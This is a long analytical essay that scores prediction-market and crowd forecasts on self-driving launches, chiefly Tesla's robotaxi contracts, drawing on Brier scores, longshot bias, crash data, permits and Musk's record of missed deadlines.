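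The June contract is much harder to judge. By its deadline, Tesla had removed the monitors from its Austin cars and had opened in Dallas and Houston. The rules required no minimum number of cars or cities, and Polymarket's traders had seen a contract pay out the previous September under a loose interpretation of public access. But the service sometimes had no cars available, so although the app was broadly accessible, the rides may not have been.

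The copy of Polymarket's page that gives the 12 January prices predates both deadlines, so neither contract can be scored from it. The March outcome makes little difference to the score, since a forecast of 53% earns a Brier score of 0.22 if the answer is Yes and 0.28 if it is No. The June outcome matters much more, because a forecast of 71% scores 0.08 on a Yes and 0.50 on a No. Readers need the official settlement before they can count the June contract as another example of excessive hope or as a success for the traders.

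Kalshi's terms for unsupervised driving instead require Tesla to have made the capability "available for public use", and a paid robotaxi service is one way to do so. A dozen cars that anyone may book fit that wording better than they fit "broadly accessible".

### California, with 500 cars and no permit

Most of Tesla's robotaxis were in California, but traders correctly thought a qualifying launch there was unlikely. Polymarket's *Will Tesla launch robotaxis in California by June 30?* (2025) had nearly the same wording as the earlier 2025 contract. That contract had resolved to No even though Tesla was already carrying Bay Area passengers with an employee in the driver's seat.

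In a copy of the page from 13 May 2026, the price was 13%. According to the summary on that page, state regulators had confirmed in March that Tesla had no permit to deploy driverless cars. Tesla held only the most basic testing permit and had logged no driverless test miles under it. To launch by the deadline, it would have had to complete the remaining stages of approval in under seven weeks.

The 13% price was too high as a forecast of that. Someone who put the true chance at 2% could buy No at 87 cents and expect to make 11 cents a share by the end of June. Part of the price may have reflected hope that the Bay Area service would count under a looser reading of the rules.

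The price was 11% on 18 May, according to Orrery, a site that displays Polymarket data. Struct's *Will Tesla launch robotaxis in California by June 30* shows that traders were paying 5 or 6 cents for Yes by mid-June. The approaching deadline is enough to explain the fall, so traders do not seem to have learned much about Tesla's plans in that month. If a 13% chance is spread evenly over the 48 days from 13 May, the same daily chance gives about 12% for the 43 days left on 18 May and 5% for the last 17 days.

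Traders bet little money at the later prices. The contract's total volume was about $108,000, and the largest of the 25 most recent trades in mid-June was worth $53. Prices in such a small market could easily stay wrong by a few points.

In September, Tesla's cars in San Francisco still needed human operators, according to Phillips. The June contract should therefore have resolved No, which would give the 13% forecast a Brier score of 0.02. Traders were somewhat too hopeful about California, but they didn't take Tesla's large supervised fleet as a sign that driverless service was near.

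### Florida, Nevada and Arizona

Kalshi traders were more hopeful about other states. In June 2026, they put the chance of a Tesla robotaxi service by the end of the year above 50% in Florida, Nevada and Arizona. Tesla had promised investors that it would be in all three by the end of June, six months earlier than the traders' deadline.

The conditions were fairly easy to meet. For Florida, Kalshi required an app open to the public, paid fares, and no driver or monitor "in the driver's seat who is actively controlling the vehicle". An employee in the passenger seat would not disqualify the service. Read literally, the rule would also allow an employee in the driver's seat who only watched, although Kalshi might not accept that. The three conditions set no minimum for the number of cars or the service area, so a few cars in a quiet suburb could be enough.

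*Tesla expands robo-taxi service to Orlando and Tampa*, from AutoTechInsight, reported that Tesla opened in Miami and then, on 21 July, in Tampa and Orlando. If Tesla charged fares in any of these cities, it met the Florida conditions more than five months before the deadline. In that case, the traders' forecast was right about Florida, and probably too low if the price was only slightly above 50%. The same launches might have been disputed under a stricter contract with a requirement like Polymarket's "broadly accessible".

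Tesla had not reached Nevada or Arizona by its July call, when Elluswamy said its unsupervised cars had driven in six cities in Texas and Florida. It was by then more than three weeks late in Las Vegas and Phoenix, but the deadline for Kalshi's contracts was 31 December. The traders' forecasts for the two states should not count as two independent tests, because both depended heavily on how quickly Tesla chose to open new markets. A company that was holding back its fleet to fix problems in Texas was likely to be late in both states.

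## Whether the prices were too high on average

On average, prices on Tesla launches were higher than the outcomes justified, while forecasts about other companies were about right. Neither finding is firm, because few forecasts can be dated and most of the Tesla forecasts depended on the same few events.

### Thirteen dated forecasts

The table covers crowd forecasts and market prices on whether a self-driving car or service would reach a milestone by a deadline. Where a question has several dated prices, the table uses the earliest. It leaves out forecasts made when the answer was already obvious, such as the 1% for Las Vegas in May 2024.

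| Event | Platform | Deadline | Forecast | Horizon | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous cars | Metaculus | 1 January 2018 | 35% | 22 months | No | 0.12 |
| Self-driving ride service | Metaculus | End of 2018 | 66% | 22 months | No | 0.44 |
| Waymo driverless service | Good Judgment Open | 30 June 2018 | 75% | 7 months | Yes | 0.06 |
| Level 3 cars on sale | Metaculus | 30 October 2022 | 50% | 18–31 months | Yes | 0.25 |
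| Self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco | Metaculus | 1 January 2024 | 12% | 6 months on average | No | 0.01 |
| Waymo in six or more metro areas | Manifold | End of 2025 | 51% | 11 months | Yes | 0.24 |
| Tesla shows full autonomy | Metaculus | End of 2021 | 1% | 2 months | No | 0.00 |
| Tesla gives more driverless rides than Waymo | Manifold | End of 2025 | 12% | About 11 months | No | 0.01 |
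| Tesla paid unsupervised service in Austin | Manifold | 30 June 2025 | 24% | 2 months | No | 0.06 |
| Tesla driverless service | Polymarket | 30 June 2025 | 14% | 2 weeks or less | No | 0.02 |
| Tesla driverless service | Polymarket | 31 July 2025 | 21% | 1 month | No | 0.04 |
| Tesla unsupervised driving | Polymarket | 31 December 2025 | 59% | 6 months | No | 0.35 |
| Tesla robotaxis in California | Polymarket | 30 June 2026 | 17% | 12 weeks | No | 0.03 |

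Some of these percentages are conversions from other figures. Metaculus asked for a date for level 3 cars, and the median date counts as a 50% forecast because forecasters give the event an even chance of happening by then. Manifold traders bet on ranges for the number of metro areas, and 51% is the total for six or more, the cutoff that splits their bets most evenly. The 12% for the Oakland taxi is the constant forecast that would have earned the same score as the crowd's forecasts over the year. The other 12% is the midpoint of a range from 7% to 17%.

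The Austin forecast is from the Manifold market *Will Tesla launch unsupervised full self driving as a paid service*, which traded at up to 24% in late April 2025. The market's rules required a No if the service needed safety drivers or was a limited beta. Tesla's June launch had safety monitors and an invitation list, so the table lists this market as a No. The 2026 California contract is also listed as a No, because Tesla's cars there still had human operators after the deadline.

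| Group | Forecasts | Average forecast | Share that happened | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 7 | 21% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Other companies, or any company | 6 | 48% | 50% | 0.19 |
| Horizon under six months | 5 | 15% | 0% | 0.03 |
| Horizon of six months or more | 8 | 45% | 38% | 0.19 |
| All | 13 | 34% | 23% | 0.13 |

The Tesla forecasts were too high by 21 points on average, but they have much better Brier scores than the other forecasts. Most of them were low probabilities, and a forecast of 14% or 21% incurs only a small penalty when the event does not happen. The other forecasts were closer to even odds, so they score worse even though their average was almost exactly right. The overall score of 0.13 is about the same as the Metaculus community's score on all subjects over the time its questions were open.

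None of the events in the five short-horizon forecasts happened, but this doesn't establish that forecasters do worse at short horizons. All five are about Tesla, and six of the eight longer-horizon forecasts are about other companies, so the effect of the horizon can't be separated from the effect of the company.

The good result for other companies would also weaken if a single forecast were changed or added. The Good Judgment crowd started at 75% on Waymo and was at 15% when the question resolved Yes. Using 15% instead of 75% in the table would lower the group's average forecast to 38%, which is too low, and raise its Brier score to 0.30. The same crowd also gave a 70% chance that General Motors would test cars in New York, which didn't happen. The table leaves out that question because it is about a test with a backup driver. Including it would make the group's average forecast slightly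 too high, at 51%, when 43% of the events happened.

### Misses that come together

Seven misses out of seven may look damning for the people who bet on Tesla. But if all seven prices were exactly right and the events were independent, the chance that none would happen is

0.99 × 0.88 × 0.76 × 0.86 × 0.79 × 0.41 × 0.83 ≈ 0.15

or 15%. The events were also far from independent, since most of them required Tesla to do without a safety monitor or open its service to everyone. In the extreme case, where a single cause decides everything, the less likely events happen only if the most likely one does. All seven would then fail whenever the 59% event failed, which is 41% of the time. The true figure is somewhere between 15% and 41%, so this result is quite compatible with correct prices.

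Seven misses would be more likely if the prices were double the true chances than if they were right. With doubled prices, the probability of seven misses would be 44% if the events were independent and about 70% if one cause decided them all. Those probabilities are about 3 times and 1.7 times what they would be if the prices were right. Someone who started out undecided should therefore lean towards thinking the prices were too high, without being confident.

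A standard formula expresses how much information related forecasts contain. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of r, their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of n independent errors varies less as n grows, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Positively correlated errors cancel less because they tend to point the same way. If each pair of errors has correlation r, n contracts are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which can't exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.8, ten contracts are equivalent to 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2, independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about 1.25.

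Seven forecasts are too few to measure r well. It is below 1, since two Polymarket contracts on Tesla with the same October 2025 deadline had opposite outcomes. If r is 0.5, the seven forecasts are worth as much as 1.75 independent ones. More forecasts about Tesla deadlines would add little to that number, but a few about Zoox or Baidu could add a lot.

### Three misses at the right price

Contracts on a series of launch deadlines can all resolve No even if traders price every one correctly. Suppose a company has a 25% chance of launching in any quarter in which it has not yet launched. At the start of the year, the correct prices are 25% for a launch by the end of March, 44% by the end of June and 58% by the end of September. There is a 42% chance (0.75³) that all three contracts will resolve No.

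An observer who then scored the series would find an average forecast of 42% and no launches. That looks like serious over-optimism, although nobody made a mistake. In one year out of four, however, the company launches in the first quarter, all three contracts pay Yes, and the same prices look far too low. There is a 32% chance that the company still hasn't launched after a full year.

The same is true if traders look at one quarter at a time and put the chance of a launch at 25% at the start of each. Three quarters in a row without a launch don't show that traders failed to learn, because a failure to launch in spring may leave the chance of a summer launch unchanged. Whether the chance should rise or fall after a delay depends on the reason for the delay.

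Polymarket's first two contracts on a Tesla driverless service are a small example. If their prices in the table were right, there was a 68% chance (0.86 × 0.79) that June and July would both pass without a launch.

### The contracts without an early price

Four Tesla contracts resolved Yes, but the table omits them because they lack a dated early price. Three were Polymarket contracts on a driverless service by October 2025, December 2025 and June 2026, for which Struct lists only the last 25 trades. The fourth was Manifold's market on the first fare without an employee aboard.

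Five Tesla contracts that resolved No are missing for the same reason. Two are Polymarket's August 2025 contract on a driverless service and its contract on unsupervised driving by June 2025. The June contract drew 408 traders and $298,000, according to Struct. The other three are the October 2025 contract on unsupervised driving, the 2025 California contract and Manifold's market on 10,000 rides.

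Adding these nine contracts to the seven in the table gives 16 resolved contracts, of which four (25%) resolved Yes. Traders were too hopeful overall only if the average price of all 16 was above 25%, which requires the nine missing prices to average more than 28%. They may well have, since the contract on unsupervised driving by December was at 59% in mid-2025. But although the table alone makes it look as if a simple count is enough, the claim that Tesla prices were too high now depends on those missing prices.

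Three contracts with an unclear settlement could also change the result. Kalshi's contract on the public release of a robotaxi was at 68% around August 2025, and Polymarket's contracts on unsupervised driving by March and June 2026 were at 29% and 44% on 12 January. Including them would make the average Tesla forecast 29%. Depending on how they settled, the share of Yes outcomes could be from 0% to 30%, and at the upper end the prices would have been about right on average.

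The contracts with a known price are not a random sample. News sites usually report a price because something surprising is happening, and with Tesla this was often a bold promise by Musk followed by a missed date. The 59% is on record because a reporter was writing about a different Tesla contract that was about to fail. Few people had a reason to record the October contract's price in July, and nobody remembers that contract as a failure of prediction markets. Experts' judgements can have a related weakness. Miller based his view that Polymarket traders are too hopeful about Tesla on markets that were still open in April 2026, when their outcomes were unknown.

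### Long shots on other subjects

Gamblers tend to pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, which economists call the favourite–longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites a study by Ali, which found it in more than 20,000 horse races. If the bias also exists in prediction markets, prices on Tesla's launches could be too high simply because most of those launches were long shots.

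The largest test of this is *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026). It covers 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026, and calculates what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held the shares until the market resolved. Shares bought for less than 10 cents would have lost 19.35% of the money spent on them, while shares bought for 90 cents or more would have gained 0.83%.

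The loss on long shots is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval includes zero, because a few events that attracted a lot of money have a large influence on the total. Long shots lose 6.3% if every contract counts equally, but gain 4.1% if related contracts are grouped into events and every event counts equally. The results differ because events with many contracts had worse returns on long shots, and counting contracts equally gives those events more weight. The sample has almost 600,000 contracts, but related ones are correlated, as with the Tesla deadlines.

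The bias also varies by subject. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found it clearly in politics and cryptocurrency, but long shots in sport made money. In technology, their closest category to driverless cars, the result depended on the weighting. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays (2026)* cites a study of 300,000 Kalshi contracts that also found the bias, and older work on baseball and ice hockey betting that found the reverse.

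Even the largest of these losses is small in cents. If buyers of 5-cent shares lose 19.35%, they lose about 1 cent per share, so the shares are worth about 4 cents. Only one forecast in the table, the 1% from 2021, was below 10%, so the study's results apply more to the last days of a contract than to prices such as 21% or 59%.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, covers the middle of the range. The study uses 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025, and keeps only prices between 5 and 95 cents for its measurements. Le fits the equation

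log-odds of Yes = a + b × log-odds of the price

where the odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it won't happen. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match the true chances. If b is greater than 1, prices are too close to 50%, so long shots cost too much and favourites too little.

On Kalshi, b averages 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closes and 1.32 when closing is more than a month away. With b at 1.32 and a at 0, a price of 21% corresponds to a true chance of about 15%. Beyond one month, b is 1.73 for politics and 1.74 for sport, but 0.96 for entertainment, where prices were about right. Le estimates that around half of the raw variation in b is noise. Le does not estimate b separately for technology launches.

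This correction lowers the average of the seven Tesla forecasts from 21% to 17%. Without the 59% forecast, the average of the other six falls from 15% to 10%, and the corrected chance that all six would miss is 53% if they are independent. The general overpricing of long shots is therefore enough to account for those six misses, although the calculation is rough because some of the forecasts are from Metaculus or Manifold and two had a horizon of a month or less.

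The general bias can't explain the 59% price on unsupervised driving by the end of 2025. Le's correction raises the price of a slight favourite, in this case to about 62%, so something else made traders too hopeful about that contract. But one case is weak evidence that traders tend to overprice driverless-car contracts in particular, because an event with a true chance of 59% fails to happen 41% of the time.

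Some people suspect that Yes shares are overpriced on every subject, whatever their price, because people enjoy betting that something will happen. Only 38.1% of the resolved Kalshi contracts in Le's data ended in Yes, but this doesn't show that Yes was too expensive. If an exchange lists ten possible temperatures for one day, nine contracts will end in No even if traders price all ten correctly. The favourite–longshot bias isn't evidence that Yes is always overpriced either, because it applies equally to a No share at 5 cents. On a launch that traders think almost certain, the bias would make Yes too cheap. Yes was usually the long shot in the Tesla markets, so a preference for Yes and a preference for long shots would look the same there.

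### Why a wrong price can last

Anyone who thinks a Yes price is too high can buy No and wait, but a few obstacles make this less attractive. They don't all push the price in the same direction.

A Yes price can stay above the real chance of a launch because betting against it ties up money until the deadline. Suppose a trader is sure that a launch within six months has a 2% chance, and could earn 5% a year by lending the money safely. To this trader, a No share will be worth 98 cents in six months. Buying it beats lending only if it costs less than 0.98 / 1.025, or 95.6 cents, so the trader won't bet against a launch when Yes is below 4.4%. With a year to wait, the threshold is 6.7%. For a trader who can make 20% a year elsewhere, the six-month threshold is about 11%.

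Buyers of Yes also tie up money, but a long shot costs them only a few cents. Tied-up money therefore raises the price of long shots and lowers the price of favourites. This fits Le's finding that prices are closest to 50% when a market is far from its end. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that losses on long shots were no smaller in events where Polymarket lets traders share collateral between contracts, which reduces the cash they need to bet against a long shot. Tied-up money is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the general bias.

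It doesn't explain the 59%. If the true chance was 20%, a No share that sold for 41 cents was worth 80 cents, and a buyer could expect to gain 95% in six months.

A fee makes small pricing errors unprofitable to correct, whether the price is too high or too low, so fees don't clearly push prices up or down. Fees hardly mattered for the Tesla contracts. Struct lists none on Polymarket's 2025 contracts, and Polymarket's 2026 California contract had collected $42 in fees on $108,000 of volume by mid-June. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found losses on long shots in markets without fees.

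When few people trade, one person's opinion or mistake can set the price. In Manifold's market on a paid Austin service, a single purchase of 50 mana, a twentieth of a new user's free allowance, raised the price from 21% to 24%. The creator of the market on 10,000 Tesla rides told a trader on Manifold that his market didn't matter much strategically because "the liquidity is terrible".

Real-money markets can be thin too. On 18 May 2026, Polymarket's California contract had only $6,300 in open orders, according to Orrery. Three days earlier, its price had fallen 41 points within an hour, to 13%. In several other hours that day it fell by 14 to 19 points, each time to between 11% and 14%, so it must have jumped back up in between. These repeated jumps look more like the result of gaps in the order book than of news about Tesla.

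In a thinly traded market where the true chance is 2%, a careless trader can make the price 20 points too high but at most 2 points too low. Random errors will therefore make long shots too expensive on average. Prices can also stay above zero after a deadline is missed. Manifold's market *Tesla launches unsupervised FSD service in Austin by December 31, 2025*, which had only 20 traders, still showed 10% after Tesla had missed both the date in the title and the 31 July deadline in the market's rules.

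**Doubt about how the rules will be read.** A trader can be right about the cars but lose because of the settlement. If a launch has a chance q, and there is a chance m that the exchange settles the contract the wrong way, the fair price of Yes is

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)m

If a launch has a 2% chance of happening by the deadline and the market has a 5% chance of resolving wrongly either way, Yes has a 6.8% chance of paying out (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05). A price of 7 cents is therefore correct for the contract, though it would look more than three times too high to someone who considered only the technology. When a launch is nearly certain, the chance of a wrong resolution lowers the price of Yes instead.

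Traders who buy No can lose money when an outcome is ambiguous. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders bet about $57 million on Kalshi and Polymarket on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at it. She danced briefly in the background without a microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket settled on Yes, while Kalshi called the outcome ambiguous and paid both sides the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Someone who had bought No on Kalshi at 95 cents, hoping to make 5 cents, would have lost 21 cents.

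Launches are especially open to such disputes because companies often start with a small group of users. Polymarket opened its US exchange to a few testers in November 2025, and traders with $59 million at stake disagreed about whether it had gone live, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). In June 2025, according to Futurism, holders of Yes shares had similarly argued that Tesla's invitation-only service counted as a launch, though the rules explicitly excluded such a service. They lost, but anyone selling Yes shares had to consider the risk that they would win.

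Tied-up money, thin trading and doubts about the rules could together plausibly add several points to the price of a long shot such as Tesla's California launch, which was at 17% in April 2026. All three affect a price near 50% differently. Doubt about the rules would have pulled the 59% contract slightly down towards 50%, so the traders who set that price probably thought the launch itself was a little more likely than 59%.

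## Why forecasts of driverless launches ran early

The general overpricing of long shots can't explain the two most hopeful forecasts that failed: 66% for a self-driving ride service by the end of 2018, and 59% for unsupervised driving by Tesla by the end of 2025. Forecasters may have seen good demonstrations and underestimated how much more reliable the cars had to become. They may have overlooked the need for permits, or trusted the dates that companies announced, above all Elon Musk's. Or they may have forecast the launch described in headlines, when the contract required something harder.

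Several of these explanations can be true at once, but the dates on record can partly distinguish between them. For instance, if permits were the main obstacle, driverless cars should have spread quickly wherever permits were easy to get.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led the AI research for Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the work as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Each further nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and Karpathy said each takes about the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

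A car needs only the first few nines of reliability (90%, then 99%) to give an impressive demonstration. Karpathy had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 and thought the technology was very close. But a car that makes a dangerous mistake every 340 miles on average will complete a 10-mile ride without one 97% of the time. Ten perfect rides would be only about 1.3 times as likely in a flawless car as in this one.

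The 340-mile figure comes from Tesla owners' crowd-sourced record of supervised driving. Fortune reported in July 2025 that the software version released a few weeks before the Austin launch made a critical error that forced the driver to take over about once every 340 miles. Daniel Reeves estimates that human drivers have a non-fatal crash about every 500,000 miles. To get from 340 miles to 500,000, Tesla would have to cut errors by a factor of about 1,500, or 3.2 nines. At the pace Karpathy remembered, that would take five to eight years.

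Tesla began carrying customers without a monitor after seven months, so this estimate was far too long. Most critical errors would not have ended in a crash, and the robotaxis probably ran newer software on streets that Tesla had chosen. But even if only one error in 100 would have caused a crash, Tesla still had 1.2 nines to go, which would have taken two to three years at the old pace. So Tesla had either sped up considerably or removed the monitors before its cars were as safe as human drivers.

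Paul Christiano drew a similar lesson from his lost bets, writing that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than results on academic benchmarks suggest, and that he had underestimated it as an outsider. One of his readers added that solving the main obstacle tends to reveal many smaller ones. Tesla's crash reports, which AGI Friday reviewed in May 2026, include examples of these smaller obstacles. One robotaxi drove into a chain across the entrance to a car park, and another burst a tyre in a pothole and may then have hit a kerb while pulling over.

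Waymo's early history fits this explanation well. Steve Mahan's ride through Austin in 2015 looked like a finished product, but Waymo needed two more years to take its employees out of part of its test fleet, and another three to open a driverless service to everyone in Phoenix. Forecasters who gave a 66% chance to a taxi service by the end of 2018 could see the demonstration but not how much reliability was still missing. The better forecasts of Waymo's later expansion also fit, because by then Waymo had reached that reliability.

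### How many miles a proof takes

A company also has to find out whether its cars are good enough, and driving alone is a slow way to do so. If a car crashes once every 500,000 miles on average, the chance that it covers m miles without a crash is

e^(−m / 500,000)

A company needs about 1.5 million crash-free miles (500,000 × ln 20) before it can say with 95% confidence that its cars crash less often than once every 500,000 miles. With one crash it needs 2.4 million miles, and with two it needs 3.1 million.

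In March 2026, Tesla had only one car running without supervision, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026). One car driving 200 miles a day would need about 20 years to cover 1.5 million miles, and twelve cars would need about 20 months. Tesla's fleet drove 558,000 miles in its best week in October, by Lambert's count, and at that rate would need less than three weeks. Waymo, at 3.9 million miles a week, would need less than three days.

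A careful company won't enlarge its fleet without evidence that the cars are safe, but a small fleet produces very little evidence. Simulations and supervised miles help, but somebody has to judge which interventions prevented a crash. The cars may also have to be better than human drivers, since Fortune (2026) mentions evidence that people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard. Showing that a car is ten times safer than a human driver would take 15 million crash-free miles.

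Tesla took the monitors out of its robotaxis before it had that much evidence. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that it at first put them in cars that followed behind. If those employees could stop the robotaxi, the January rides were not yet driverless. By 22 July, Tesla had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor aboard, a quarter of the distance needed even with a perfect record. It reached a million miles on 3 September.

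Anyone who expected Tesla to wait for statistical proof would therefore have predicted the first rides too late. The need for proof better explains why citywide service took longer than traders expected.

### Tesla's and Waymo's crashes

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, far more than these minimum distances. Waymo compares their crash rates with its estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

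| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown. In an earlier paper, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles. The reduction is now 93% over almost five times that distance.

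Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but it uses crash reports that regulators require and lists the ones it counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The human figures are less reliable, because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, that rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The results apply only to urban roads mapped in advance, like those Waymo uses, as Quartz (2026) noted.

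David Zipper of MIT, whom Fortune quoted in February 2026, thinks nobody yet knows whether a trip is more likely to end in a crash with a robotaxi or a human driver. That is fair for minor crashes, since human drivers report so few of them. But the difference in injuries is too large for the known flaws in the data to explain.

Tesla's record is shorter and much harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, and put this at eight times the human rate. But robotaxi companies must report even minor contact, including cases where another driver hits their parked car. AGI Friday later reviewed 17 crash reports covering roughly two million miles. It found that Tesla's car was at fault in five or six of the 17. In seven others, another vehicle hit a robotaxi that was stopped or creeping forward.

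The cars were at fault in one crash every 330,000 to 400,000 miles, within the newsletter's range of 100,000 to 500,000 miles for human drivers. With only six such crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 150,000 to 900,000 miles. Most of the rides had a monitor aboard, so the record measures the car and the monitor together.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by the Tesla critic Brad Munchen, lists 24 crashes without a monitor in nearly two million miles up to the end of September 2026. Tesla's mileage figures suggest that mileage rose faster than crashes, although Munchen's newsletter warns of the reverse. Nine of the crashes happened over no more than about 500,000 miles up to the end of July, and the other 15 over about 1.5 million miles in August and September. The rate fell from at least one crash every 56,000 miles to about one every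 100,000.

At least one of Tesla's 24 crashes sent somebody to hospital for treatment. Waymo puts the human rate in Austin at 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, which would mean about six injury crashes over the distance Tesla's cars drove. If Tesla had only one, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 1% chance of doing so well. That chance rises to 10% with the lower human rate for Phoenix, which may be a fairer comparison because Tesla's cars often kept to quiet neighbourhoods. Tesla's cars may well have been safer than human drivers by then, but the evidence is far weaker than it is for Waymo's.

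Even the number of injuries is in dispute. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-written news brief, summarises a safety report in which Tesla listed no injuries in 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that two of the Cybercab's first eight crashes injured someone, both in high-speed trials with a test driver. Tesla may have left test cars out of its report.

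Crash rates also don't count the times a car gets stuck. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving a Tesla, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a crash under a remote driver. A car that often needs rescuing is expensive to run even if it never hurts anyone, which is another reason a company might keep its fleet small.

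### Permits in Texas and California

Miller explains the high prices of bets on Tesla's launch differently. He argues that many traders on Polymarket ask whether the cars can drive themselves when they should ask whether regulators will let them, so traders can be right about the software and still expect the launch too soon.

His first example is the contract on driverless Teslas in California by 30 June 2026, which was at 17% when he wrote in April. California requires a company to test with a driver, then without one, and then to get permission to deploy. Carrying paying passengers requires separate approval. Tesla was at the start of this process with 12 weeks left, and better software could not have shortened it by much. A price of 17% therefore makes little sense unless traders had overlooked the permits or hoped for a loose reading of the rules.

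Miller's argument explains an error of perhaps 15 points in California but not the largest miss, the contract at 59%, because Tesla could have met that contract's conditions in Texas. Gitlin (2025), in *Three crashes in the first day?*, describes the rules there as much more permissive than California's, and Tesla launched in Austin without a comparable series of permits. Traders who expected unsupervised driving by the end of 2025 were wrong about how soon Tesla would trust its cars.

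Tesla's slow growth in Texas is the best evidence that regulation was not the whole cause of the delays. Tesla kept safety monitors in its Austin cars for seven months, had one unsupervised car in March 2026, and had only dozens across Texas and Florida in July. If permits had been the only obstacle, it should have removed the monitors at once and multiplied its fleet within months. The fleet grew to hundreds of cars in the autumn although Texas had not relaxed its rules, so the change must have come from Tesla, through better software, more confidence or a supply of Cybercabs.

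Tesla was also still absent from Arizona and Nevada in late July 2026, though Waymo and Zoox were already carrying passengers there without drivers, so the rules in both states evidently allowed such a service. Hudson Labs, a research firm that tracks Musk's predictions, makes the same point about his April 2020 promise that robotaxi functionality would be ready that year, subject to regulatory approval. The software still needed a supervising driver, so approval was not the only thing missing.

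Regulation explains where companies deployed their cars. Kothari notes that the vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. Waymo opened to everyone in Phoenix almost three years before it began public service in San Francisco, where it started with a waiting list. It did not get permission to serve the wider Bay Area until August 2026.

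Companies may also hold back in a permissive state because they fear what regulators would do after a bad crash. Cruise took all its cars off the road after one accident in San Francisco and the company's handling of it. This caution comes from both regulation and doubts about reliability, since a company confident in its cars has less to fear.

Federal rules seem to have affected the timing less. 苏 (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that the US road-safety agency had sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab meets federal standards, with answers due by 30 October 2026. By then the car had been carrying paying passengers for eight weeks. The inquiry could still slow Tesla's expansion, but it did not delay the launch.

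### Musk's dates

Hudson Labs (2026) checks each of Musk's public predictions about Tesla against its deadline. Of his predictions from February 2019 to January 2022, eleven concerned autonomy or robotaxis, and ten of those missed their deadlines. He predicted that a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 and that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel by the end of that year. The one success was a promise in October 2020 to release a limited beta of Full Self-Driving eight days later, and that software needed a supervising driver.

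Four of the ten misses had the same deadline, the end of 2020, so the ten are not independent tests. Of the 33 predictions Musk made on other subjects in the same period that had a clear outcome, only seven came true on time. Most delays to his factories and events lasted months, but the robotaxis he thought possible in some markets in 2021 arrived in June 2025, three and a half years after the deadline, and still had human monitors.

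A trader could have estimated the odds of the next prediction coming true from this record of one success in 11. A common rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives (1 + 1) / (11 + 2), or 15%. Polymarket's June 2025 contract stood at 14% when Musk recommended it to his followers, so its traders had discounted his words about as heavily as the record justified. The 59% on unsupervised driving was far above 15%.

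Musk kept his date for opening a service in Austin in June 2025. As with the beta release, he had promised something soon, and a human still supervised the product. Someone who separated promises like these from his more ambitious ones would have taken the Austin date seriously, but not his claim that the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year.

The other dated prices suggest that traders gave his promises some weight but did not fully believe them. Soon after he promised fully autonomous cars by 2018, Metaculus forecasters put the chance at only 35%. The price for unsupervised driving also fell after his optimistic earnings call in October 2025.

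Traders seem to have been more skeptical of launches by near dates than by distant ones. Two weeks before a deadline, anyone can see whether Tesla has opened its app to the public, but six months before, traders have much less to observe and rely more on the company's statements. A proper test would compare prices just before and just after each announcement, but the dated prices are too far apart in time.

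Musk's supporters may also have pushed prices up with their own money. Yet the account that put about $50,000 into Yes on the June 2025 contract paid an average of only 12 cents a share, so enough sceptics were selling to keep the price low. A buyer of that size could have moved a thinner market much further. But anyone sure of a No stood to make a large profit by selling the contract at 59%, so supporters could hardly have held the price there unless many other traders also thought it reasonable.

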